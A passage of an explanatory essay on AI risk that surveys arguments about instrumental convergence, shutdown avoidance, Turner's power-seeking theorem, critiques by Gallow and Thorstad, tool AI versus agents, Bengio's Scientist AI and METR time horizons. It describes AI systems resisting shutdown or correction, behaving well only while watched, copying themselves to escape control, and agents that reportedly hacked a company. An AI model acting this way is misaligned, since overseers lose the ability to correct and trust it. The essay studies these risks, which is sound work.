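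None of this proves that films cause the fear. Frightened people may seek out such films, or writers may choose the subject because their audiences already fear losing control.

### Whether explaining the fear discredits it

Some people dismiss the fear because it resembles fiction. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* mocks the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a machine that uses up the world's resources making paperclips. It calls the scenario "straight out of The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a 1797 poem in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. The scenario does resemble the poem, but that doesn't show it is impossible. The broom floods the house because it carries out its order and nobody present knows how to cancel it, not because it is malevolent.

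People can also argue for the fear without relying on the stories. *Should we be afraid of AI?* quotes the British mathematician Irving John Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In the 1960s, Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Good remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, but the soundness of his argument doesn't depend on who else had imagined its conclusion.

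Explaining where a fear comes from discredits it only if the same cause would have produced the fear even without any danger. The fear of nuclear waste is a useful comparison. *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste* (Slovic, Flynn and Layman, 1991) traces it to images of dread that date back to the discovery of radioactivity. Nuclear weapons later connected those images to reality, and the mishandling of waste from military sites gave people a reason to distrust those in charge. Although the images came before the weapons, radiation can kill people. But the images were not evidence of how safe a particular storage site was.

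Some causes of the fear of AI track danger better than others. Losing control of a machine is a real hazard because any fault, whether a bug, a badly stated objective or a malicious owner's instruction, does more damage when nobody can stop it. This would be true even if machines had no motives. Conflicting interests are also a reasonable worry, since an app designed to profit its developers may well cost its users money. Even "dread" may be less emotional than it sounds. Psychologists disagree about whether this factor reflects a feeling or mainly a judgement that the consequences would be severe, and that judgement could be a sober one for a technology that might kill a great many people.

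By contrast, a robot's looks are a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A silicone face may make people uneasy, but it doesn't enable the robot to do anything new. Unfamiliarity is a better guide than looks, because a new system has a short safety record, but it is imperfect, because people may also find a thoroughly tested system strange.

The fear is misplaced when a machine only seems to be out of human control. Newspapers found the pilot model of Turing's ACE, an early computer, "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb" and warned that thinking machines would make people redundant or even extinct (Oxford University Press, 2018). The ACE carried out only the calculations that people programmed into it, so the papers were wrong about it, although their concern about jobs looks more reasonable for some of its successors.

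Public concern can also spread for social reasons. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argue that risks experts consider minor often alarm the public because hazards interact with psychological, social and cultural processes. For example, a vivid story about a robot that "refused" an order might frighten millions of people even if a loose cable caused the failure.

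Too little fear may be more dangerous than too much. A trading algorithm has no face and is rarely a film villain, yet it can lose a fortune before anyone intervenes. Someone who has happily used a chatbot every day for a year may still feel safe with it after its developers give it access to email and a bank account. People can also feel in control when they are not. A tired employee asked to approve two hundred of an AI agent's actions in an afternoon may click "yes" each time without reading.

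To find out how often people make either mistake, researchers would have to compare how threatening people find different systems with how easily someone can stop or correct each one. The robot video, ShopWise and ChatBanker experiments could not do this because they tested how people responded to descriptions of machines, not whether people could recognise a machine that was out of control.

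## The view that general, autonomous AI is a danger of its own kind

Some researchers believe that a very capable AI system that was both general and autonomous would be dangerous even if people had given it a harmless goal. They argue that even without anger or a desire for freedom, such a system would have a reason to resist correction and might succeed. Critics mainly dispute how often real systems would have this reason and how far they would go because of it.

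### A chess robot with a reason to stay on

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He claims that even a robot that only plays chess would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. Omohundro (2016) condenses the reasoning to one sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A machine that is off plays no chess, so a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

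Omohundro calls this tendency a "drive", by which he means a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Filing a tax return every year is a drive in this sense, since people do it because of what happens if they don't, rather than from an urge. Careful design could therefore, in principle, prevent the tendency.

The robot's makers chose its final goal, and the robot never replaces it. Staying switched on is only an instrumental goal. People who say AI is safe as long as humans set its goals have not answered Omohundro's argument, because humans set his robot's goal.

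### Why intelligence would not fix the goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and this skill doesn't determine which goal to have. A superintelligence that aims to win at chess might therefore never decide that chess isn't worth fighting over. It could understand that people find its goal pointless and still pursue it.

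Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has warned about the technology for two decades, pictures a map of all possible minds on which humans occupy a tiny circle. Human motives, he argues, are therefore a poor guide to how other minds would behave. He warns against assuming that machines will have human feelings, kindness or common sense.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent machine devoted to making paperclips could exist, but not that anyone is likely to build one. The argument that general AI is dangerous needs further steps to show that the danger is probable.

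### Different goals, similar means

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that sufficiently intelligent agents tend to share intermediate goals even when their final goals differ. *Instrumental Divergence*, a critique of the thesis by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, lists five such goals from Bostrom's work: staying in existence, keeping one's final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

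A machine built to calculate digits of pi and one built to paint a company's logo on the Moon would have unrelated final goals, but both would need energy and equipment. Both would also have a reason to keep their goals. If engineers reprogrammed the first machine to write poetry, it would calculate fewer digits of pi, which is a bad result by its current goal.

Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it is "dead", so it has a reason to keep itself running even though nobody programmed it to value its own existence. It would have the same reason on almost any other errand.

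In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell adds a hypothetical case of a badly specified goal. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of the disease every few seconds. Within weeks, the system has given every living human tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. The goal is noble, but it leaves out almost everything else people care about.

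The danger in these two examples arises when a system has both a faulty goal and a reason to stop anyone from changing it. People would quickly fix the cancer system's badly stated goal if they could correct the system, and the coffee robot's resistance to being shut down might do little harm if its goal were exactly right. Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has misunderstood them.

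### When resistance would succeed

The argument also requires a system competent enough to foresee attempts at correction and defeat them, for instance by copying itself to other computers or by behaving well until nobody can stop it. A reason to resist is harmless in a machine without that ability. If a coffee robot tried to stop its owner from switching it off, the owner could pick it up and remove the battery.

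Bostrom concluded in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that there were grounds for fearing that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". Gallow points out that Bostrom hedged this claim and never set out a careful argument for it. Yudkowsky, who hedges much less, wrote in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present circumstances, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". In his view, the machine could kill people without hating them, because their bodies contain atoms it could use for something else.

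Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the same conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train modern AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so developers can't choose the goals that result. This is a stronger claim than Omohundro's, because his chess robot has the goal its makers intended, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that future systems won't.

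### What generality adds

Omohundro's imagined chess robot is very different from today's chess engines. An engine evaluates only board positions and picks from a list of legal moves, none of which can stop someone from unplugging it. The robot has the same narrow goal, but it also understands that it runs on electricity, that people can cut the power, and that it could try to stop them.

So the robot can understand and do many things, but its goal is narrow. This answers the common objection that a machine with a simple goal must itself be simple. A general-purpose system could use all its knowledge of software, money and human nature to reach a very narrow goal.

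A general-purpose system can learn about the people who oversee it. A program that only reads medical scans has no information about when its engineers go home or what would make them suspicious. A system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing could predict which behaviour would alarm its overseers and avoid it while they were watching, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence about its goal.

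Aguirre also argues that people are so effective because they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that a machine with high levels of all three could replace them wholesale, even without outwitting anyone. When a narrow system takes over a task, the person who used to do it can supervise or do something else, but a system that could do any job could also do the supervising. If a country let such systems run its power grid, banks and hospitals, switching them off might be technically easy but still unthinkable, because no one would be left who knew how to do the work.

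Aguirre expects superintelligent systems to operate hundreds of times faster than people, which would make them harder to control. At 300 times human speed, a system could do 300 days' worth of thinking while a committee spent one day deciding whether to stop it. He concludes that AGI would absorb power rather than give it to the company or country that built it, and that many of the risks would remain even if engineers learned to make AI reliably do what people want.

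The case depends as much on autonomy as on generality, because a chatbot that only answers questions leaves people to act on the answers. Those who hold this view fear a system that can both think of many ways around its overseers and carry them out.

### Counting outcomes

A simple calculation shows why an agent might favour staying on even if it placed no special value on survival. Suppose the agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among *k* outcomes. An observer who knows nothing about what the agent values treats the value of each outcome as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution.

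Shutting down leaves one outcome and staying on leaves *k*, and each of these *k* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is therefore best with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). That is 50% if staying on leaves one outcome, 75% if it leaves 3, and 99% if it leaves 99.

Shutdown is still better than any given alternative half the time. But staying on is the better choice if even one alternative is better than shutdown. Greater generality raises *k*, because a system that can do more things can reach more outcomes. A chess engine never faces this choice, because none of its moves turns it off.

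The result depends on the assumptions that the agent always picks the best outcome, can reach every outcome with certainty, and values each outcome independently of the others. The last assumption would fail if, for example, every outcome in which the agent stays on also required it to deceive its owner, and it strongly disliked deception. It would then value all of those outcomes less, however many there were.

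### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical theory. They wanted to find out whether people worry about power-seeking only because they attribute human motives to machines, as some sceptics had suggested.

Their agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state gives it a certain reward, and the agent follows an optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there, across a range of possible goals. In symbols,

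POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the current state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onward. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, and E is the average over possible goals. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't affect, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit.

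In this sense, a state has more power when it gives the agent more options. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move once to another state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by shuffling a set of rewards among the states. Suppose a robot can end up in the kitchen, in the garden or switched off, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign them. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of the six, so staying on is best in the other four. That is two-thirds, which matches the formula *k*/(*k* + 1) for *k* = 2.

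The theorem extends this comparison to much more complicated environments. If the options left by one choice include a relabelled copy of those left by another, at least as many shufflings of the rewards favour the first choice as the second. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises only its average reward over an unlimited future, and that it can never leave the shutdown state. Under these conditions, optimal policies for most rewards avoid shutdown. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, most rewards, including those unrelated to the game's score, make it best to avoid an immediate death.

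This is good evidence that avoiding shutdown doesn't require a humanlike fear of death. But real agents rarely find the best policy, and they usually can't observe everything that matters. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to such agents, but they don't prove it. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the theory to policies that are close to the best.

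"Power" also has a weaker meaning in the theorem than in ordinary speech, because an agent with more options need not have power *over* anyone. The 2019 paper conjectures that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but adds that no one yet has a formal understanding of when power-seeking agents would disempower the agents around them.

### Whether training changes the odds

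Developers train an AI system to be useful and correct it when it misbehaves, rather than picking its goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this undermines the theorem as a prediction. He imagines deciding whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his values among these options would make a crime his best choice. It doesn't follow that he nearly became a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Nor does adding more crimes to the list make him more likely to commit one.

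Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides outcomes into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If staying on leads to 3 outcomes and Dreamland contains 297, then staying on is best for an agent with random values only 1% of the time. Either engineers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. If the agent would treat them that way, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

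This is a serious objection to counting outcomes, but it doesn't undermine Russell's coffee robot example. The robot has a reason to stay on because its errand is unfinished, regardless of what share of all possible goals would favour shutdown. Training might even make such reasons more common than they would be by chance, since companies want agents that keep working until a job is done. But developers can also train an agent to stop when told, so whether it stops depends on which lesson it learns better.

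People who defend the argument also reply that training leaves the goal partly open. Thorstad himself describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Collecting keys and opening chests went together in training, so the agent's behavior there was compatible with more than one goal. When keys were later plentiful, the agent collected them and ignored the chests. "Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents", a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, applies Turner's theorem to such agents.

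Thorstad answers that the chest agent was a very simple system, and that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is less likely to make this kind of mistake. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o Russell's goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the idea that a superintelligence would take every instruction literally. It is much weaker evidence about how a system will act, because a system can give the right answer in a conversation and act differently during a long task. For example, the OpenAI agents hacked another company in the summer of 2026, even though the models they ran on could presumably have explained why the agents shouldn't do so.

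### Wanting power and taking it

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has randomly chosen desires, and asks what follows from rationality alone. His first point is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him get many things he wants, but he won't try to become one because the money isn't worth the time it would take. Similarly, if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve her mind would delay the milk.

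Gallow proves that when Sia faces a single decision between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. He finds a bias towards keeping options open only when some choices lead to further choices. In his example, Sia can take today's prize and end the game or wait for tomorrow's. She will probably wait, because today's prize has to beat all the later ones, just as shutdown has to beat all *k* alternatives in the calculation above.

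But a preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing opens up more possible plans. Gallow is also unsure that killing humans would leave Sia with more choices, since other agents tend to create new decisions for her.

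Gallow finds two other biases, one towards actions with less uncertain results and one towards keeping present desires. None of the three biases makes any particular act likely. Similarly, a person asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains "grains of truth", but that they don't support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

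Some people reply that a superintelligence would seek power more often than a human would because the drawbacks of seeking it would be smaller. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of Sia's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as boredom or distaste, but greater competence can lower the risk of failure whatever the agent wants. A plan that would be foolish for a weak system could therefore be rational for a strong one with the same goal.

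The bias towards keeping present desires may matter most for human control, because correcting an AI system often means changing what it pursues. Gallow concedes that Sia might not let people shut her down to alter her desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a 2025 paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, denies even this. It argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so does not fail to do what that goal requires.

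In response to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong argues that developers will probably build agents that judge the whole future by their present values, since humans are roughly like this and current AI systems seem to be a bit like it too. A father who cares about his children, for example, wouldn't take a pill that made him stop caring, even though he wouldn't mind afterwards. If AI agents are like the father, the timing problem offers little protection. How much it offers therefore depends on what kind of agents people build, which the definition of rationality can't settle.

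Thorstad also objects that an agent can want some power without wanting enough of it to ruin everyone else. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that anyone predicting catastrophe must show that a wide range of AI agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad calls this claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and argues that neither Turner's theorem nor the usual examples of faulty goals establishes it.

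A goal can be faulty without being catastrophic. As Thorstad notes, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those people want it to have, but it would be very unlikely to conquer the world. To do that, it would have to place far too little value on avoiding human disempowerment, or so much value on something else that it outweighed the harm to humans.

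Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, partly because it may care somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere. The comparison offers limited comfort, because states often hold back for fear of retaliation, and powerful states have destroyed much weaker societies. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are concerned with a system so far ahead of people that it would have no retaliation to fear, so only its concern for them could restrain it.

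Gallow and Thorstad thus show that catastrophe does not follow from rationality and random goals. They don't show that a superintelligence would be safe, and Gallow says that finding out whether it would be requires empirical work on what desires future systems are likely to have. Someone who believes in the danger can accept this and still be alarmed, because people might build a superintelligence before anyone has done that work. How alarmed to be depends on how reliably training produces agents that care about people and accept correction, which is an engineering question that analyzing the concept of a goal can't settle.

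### Forbidding the combination

Aguirre proposes keeping powerful AI but forbidding systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and superhuman intelligence. His proposal would allow a superhuman program for designing medicines, or a broad assistant that worked under close supervision. He expects this "Tool AI" to deliver most of what people want from AGI, including scientific discoveries and better medicine and education. Developers could combine several tools into a larger system as long as people could still control it.

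Aguirre would enforce the ban mainly by regulating computing power, because the most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of it. Companies would have to measure and report how much they used. Governments would set hard caps on the computation used to train a system and to run it. The cap on running it is partly meant to stop it from operating too fast for people to follow. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks inspectors could verify the caps through the supply chain, with help from security features in the chips.

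Aguirre would also make developers of systems that combined all three properties strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Developers of weaker, narrower or less independent systems could qualify for protection from this rule, which would give companies a financial reason to avoid the combination. He would require extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone could develop the most dangerous systems. He wants national rules first and international agreements later.

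Instrumental convergence is only one reason for this proposal. Aguirre also fears that a few companies would control much of the economy, that AI would help people create new weapons, and that rival countries would go to war to stop one another from getting ahead. Someone who found Gallow and Thorstad persuasive could still support the caps for those reasons. A critic could reply that an obedient superintelligence might prevent more disasters than it caused, and that banning it would sacrifice those benefits to avoid an unproven danger. Aguirre is open to building such systems later, but only once people understand how to do it safely and humanity as a whole has decided to.

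The proposal is weak in practice because computing power doesn't directly measure any of the three properties. A narrow weather model might use a lot of computing power, while better methods could make a smaller system general and autonomous under the cap. A system can also easily stop being Tool AI after training, because a company can turn a closely supervised chatbot into an agent without enlarging the underlying model. Regulators would therefore have to watch what companies connect their models to, as well as how they train them.

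## The view that agency is the danger and generality is not

Aguirre would forbid a combination of three properties, but other researchers think a system can know a lot about everything and still be safe, provided it doesn't pursue goals in the world. In their view, people could get most of the benefits of general AI from a broad system that only answers questions, or from many systems with limited jobs. Critics reply that advice can do as much harm as action, and that companies will turn good advisers into agents because agents are worth more. Events since 2022 have largely confirmed the critics' prediction about companies, but have also shown that a broad system doesn't have to be an agent.

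### An adviser that doesn't act

Holden Karnofsky made an early case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then helping to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why he would not recommend the institute, where Yudkowsky worked. One reason was that the institute seemed to assume AGI would be an agent.

His example of a safer machine was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. The program might get his destination wrong, but it has no reason to trick him, because it isn't trying to make him drive anywhere.

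Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely results and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all existing software, so he expected them to be able to do the same with AGI.

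Such a tool has no aim that a misleading answer could serve. This makes it different from an agent that people have confined, which still has an aim and might work toward it through the answers it gives them.

Tool AI would also give people a chance to catch mistakes. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an AGI it believed had benevolent goals, and that 100 brilliant experts had checked the reasoning. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He admitted he had no tight argument for the figure, but his point about testing doesn't depend on it. With a tool, people could read a plan's predicted consequences and test a small part of it first.

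### Many limited services

Karnofsky's tool might still be one enormous system. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) instead proposes a large collection of AI services, each with a limited job, that together would cover every task, including those that need superhuman ability.

His main example of a system that could have very broad knowledge and a very narrow job is a translation service. It takes in one text, produces another and is then finished. Knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology would improve its translations, so the best translator might know more than any human. But if developers optimised it only for quality and efficiency, it would use its computing power to translate, not to plan for the future.

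The collection could also take on tasks that nobody had foreseen, because developing new services would itself be a service. If a hospital wanted a program to schedule its operating theatres, the development service would interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, then build and test a scheduler. Staff could test the finished scheduler thoroughly before relying on it, and it would not rewrite itself afterwards, as a self-modifying system might.

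Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a superintelligent system can have the goal of completing a single translation. Surviving until next year would not help it do that. Like Russell's coffee robot, it would still have a reason to resist interruption until it finished, but a system with an hour's work left has much less use for money, allies or spare computers than one with an endless project.

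In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler described agents as only one kind of product among many in this scheme. He thought people would have remarkably little incentive to build risky agents that transform themselves, because the services could already do whatever such an agent was good for. He also lists several risks from the services themselves, including that they might strengthen bad actors and help people build dangerous agents.

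### A scientist with no stake in the result

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helped develop deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without having goals in the world.

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals and what actions it can take. A brilliant person who is completely paralysed, for example, can't act on the world. Engineers could make AI safer by narrowing its knowledge, limiting its actions or restricting how far ahead it can plan. Bengio and colleagues would keep its knowledge broad and leave out the goals.

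Scientist AI has two main components. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Suppose two theories of a disease remain plausible, one with a probability of 70% and the other with 30%. The first theory gives a new drug a 90% chance of working, and the second gives it 20%. The inference machine would combine them:

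0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

The non-agentic system would report a 69% chance, whereas a system that used only the more likely theory would report 90%. It could also suggest an experiment for which the two theories predict different results, so scientists could learn which is right without letting an AI agent run the laboratory.

Language models can pick up human motives from the writing they imitate, whereas a Scientist AI would try to explain that writing. If it read "I must survive at any cost" in a diary, it should learn why people write such things without acquiring the same determination.

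A prediction can still influence events. If a trusted system forecast that a candidate would lose an election, her supporters might stay home and make the forecast come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking the system what would happen if it did not exist or could not affect anything.

They want to use Scientist AI in research, including research on building smarter AI safely, and as a guardrail for agents. If a coding agent proposed deleting a database, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the guardrail would block the deletion if the estimate was above a limit people had chosen. This would be hard to do cheaply. Bengio says the guard must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

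Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports. The nonprofit started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

In July 2026, LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a mathematical argument for the design's safety. The accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, explains that training would reward the predictor for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for what happens after people read its answers. A chatbot trained on users' approval may learn to flatter because flattery pleases users, but the predictor's training would not reward flattery.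 The predictor would also learn to distinguish "someone claimed that X is true" from "X is true".

The paper's central result is that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to coordinate dishonesty across many separate answers, and nothing in its training would push it to do so. But the proof protects people only if engineers can meet its conditions, and the paper discusses what a concrete design would require. LawZero describes its result as a mathematical framework. The framework is good evidence that broad competence without goals is a coherent aim, but only a working system could show that it is practical at the scale of the leading agents.

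### When advice is dangerous

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky objected that people often can't check a powerful planner's advice. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Doctors ask why, but the full explanation is too complicated for any human to verify. Moves by Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, were similarly hard to explain, because each came from a search through billions of possible continuations. The doctors would have to take the advice on faith, and a harmful protein would do the same damage whether a person or a robot made it.

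Asking for understandable answers can cause other problems. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system confidently replies that he will soon die whatever he does. The patient despairs and takes his own life, so the forecast comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. The system only displayed a sentence, but it chose that sentence for its effect on the reader.

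The later proposals partly answer this objection. Drexler would optimise advice for the results it would bring if followed, not for whether the client follows it. Bengio and colleagues would have the system make predictions about an imagined world in which no patient reads the forecast, so the system could not make it come true. These safeguards address manipulation but not mistakes. With a well-calibrated tool, the doctors could at least see that it gave the protein only a 69% chance of working, but they would still depend on the tool for that number.

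A tool might also honestly advise its owner to stop using it as a tool. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI is one of its owner's most useful resources, so the best plan it can find may be one that it carries out itself. The owner can refuse, but may lose a lot by doing so.

### The price of asking permission

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that most users would not accept that tradeoff. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and they would rather not do the driving.

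Suppose a job takes 600 steps and a person needs one minute to approve each, for a total of 600 minutes. If the AI needs ten seconds per step, the job takes 700 minutes with approval and 100 without. Even an AI that worked instantly would shorten the supervised job by only a seventh, because approval would still take 600 minutes.

Gwern bases this argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the benefit of speeding up the rest. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

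A company could save most of the ten hours by asking a person to approve only the risky steps. If 30 of the 600 steps needed approval, the person would spend half an hour on the job. This works only if the risky steps can be identified in advance, a task Bengio and colleagues would give to their guardrail. The time needed is therefore a strong argument against approving every step, but a much weaker one against supervision in general.

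The human may also contribute less as the machine improves. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first they chose most of the moves themselves, and later they chose among moves the programs suggested. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games. Chess suits machines unusually well, though, because everyone agrees on the rules and on what counts as winning. Someone supervising an office agent may notice that a technically correct step would offend an important client.

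Much software already acts without human approval. Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky mentions cars that adjust their own fuel mix, factory robots, and programs that trade shares in microseconds. These examples undermine Karnofsky's claim that software normally works as a tool. But they are all narrow, and nobody needs to approve a change in the fuel mix partly because the program can do little else.

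### Whether acting helps a system learn

Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools. AlphaGo first reached about professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then try positions that were not in the records.

Outside games, too, a system can learn more when it chooses its own data. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip a cup, so a system that studies only recordings of random movements has almost no successes to learn from. A system that controls the arm can repeat its most promising attempt with small changes. Choosing data helps even a program that only sorts photographs. If it has 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat, it will learn more by getting more pictures of cats than by receiving another random batch.

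The argument also has a logical version. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best possible agent must perform at least as well as the best possible tool. That is true, but it doesn't show how much better the agent would be, or whether the improvement would justify the risk.

A system that learned by acting also doesn't have to keep acting once people use it. Developers could let it practise in a simulation and then sell it as an adviser. This would preserve Karnofsky's separation of calculating from acting, but the adviser might have picked up unwanted goals in training. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues want to change how developers train AI as well as restrict what it may do afterward.

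### From chatbots to agents

Language models are evidence for both sides. They gained most of their breadth by learning to predict fixed collections of text rather than by acting in the world, so Karnofsky was right that a machine could be very broad without being much of an agent. But the text describes people pursuing goals, and Gwern, updating his essay later, was struck by how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could imitate agents after learning only to predict.

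Companies then began to train models on chains of actions. They gave a model a mathematics or programming problem with a checkable answer and rewarded it for steps that led to the solution. The best score on one test of software engineering rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024, according to TIME. The gain fits Gwern's claim that acting helps a system learn, though other improvements may explain some of it.

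The commercial part of his forecast has proved even more accurate. The chatbot makers now sell agents that use a computer to finish a job. TIME reports that by mid-2025 companies such as OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents to create virtual employees. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

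Drexler's forecast has a mixed record. He expected specialised systems to provide different services, but a single language model can now translate, summarise and write programs. He also underestimated the demand for general agents, if current products count as the kind he meant. However, he was writing about agents that transform themselves, and most people use today's agents for bounded jobs such as repairing a program.

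METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has measured how quickly agents have improved. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

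METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, one of 214 minutes. METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours, more than 270 times GPT-4's figure. A March 2026 correction by METR lowered recent models' results by up to 20%, which is small compared with the increase since GPT-4.

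METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find a model's horizon, it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them, and it has too few that are hard enough for the newest models. If a model completes even the hardest tasks, METR can establish only a minimum for its horizon. METR also said its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust, so its measurements can't show how much horizons have grown since the spring.

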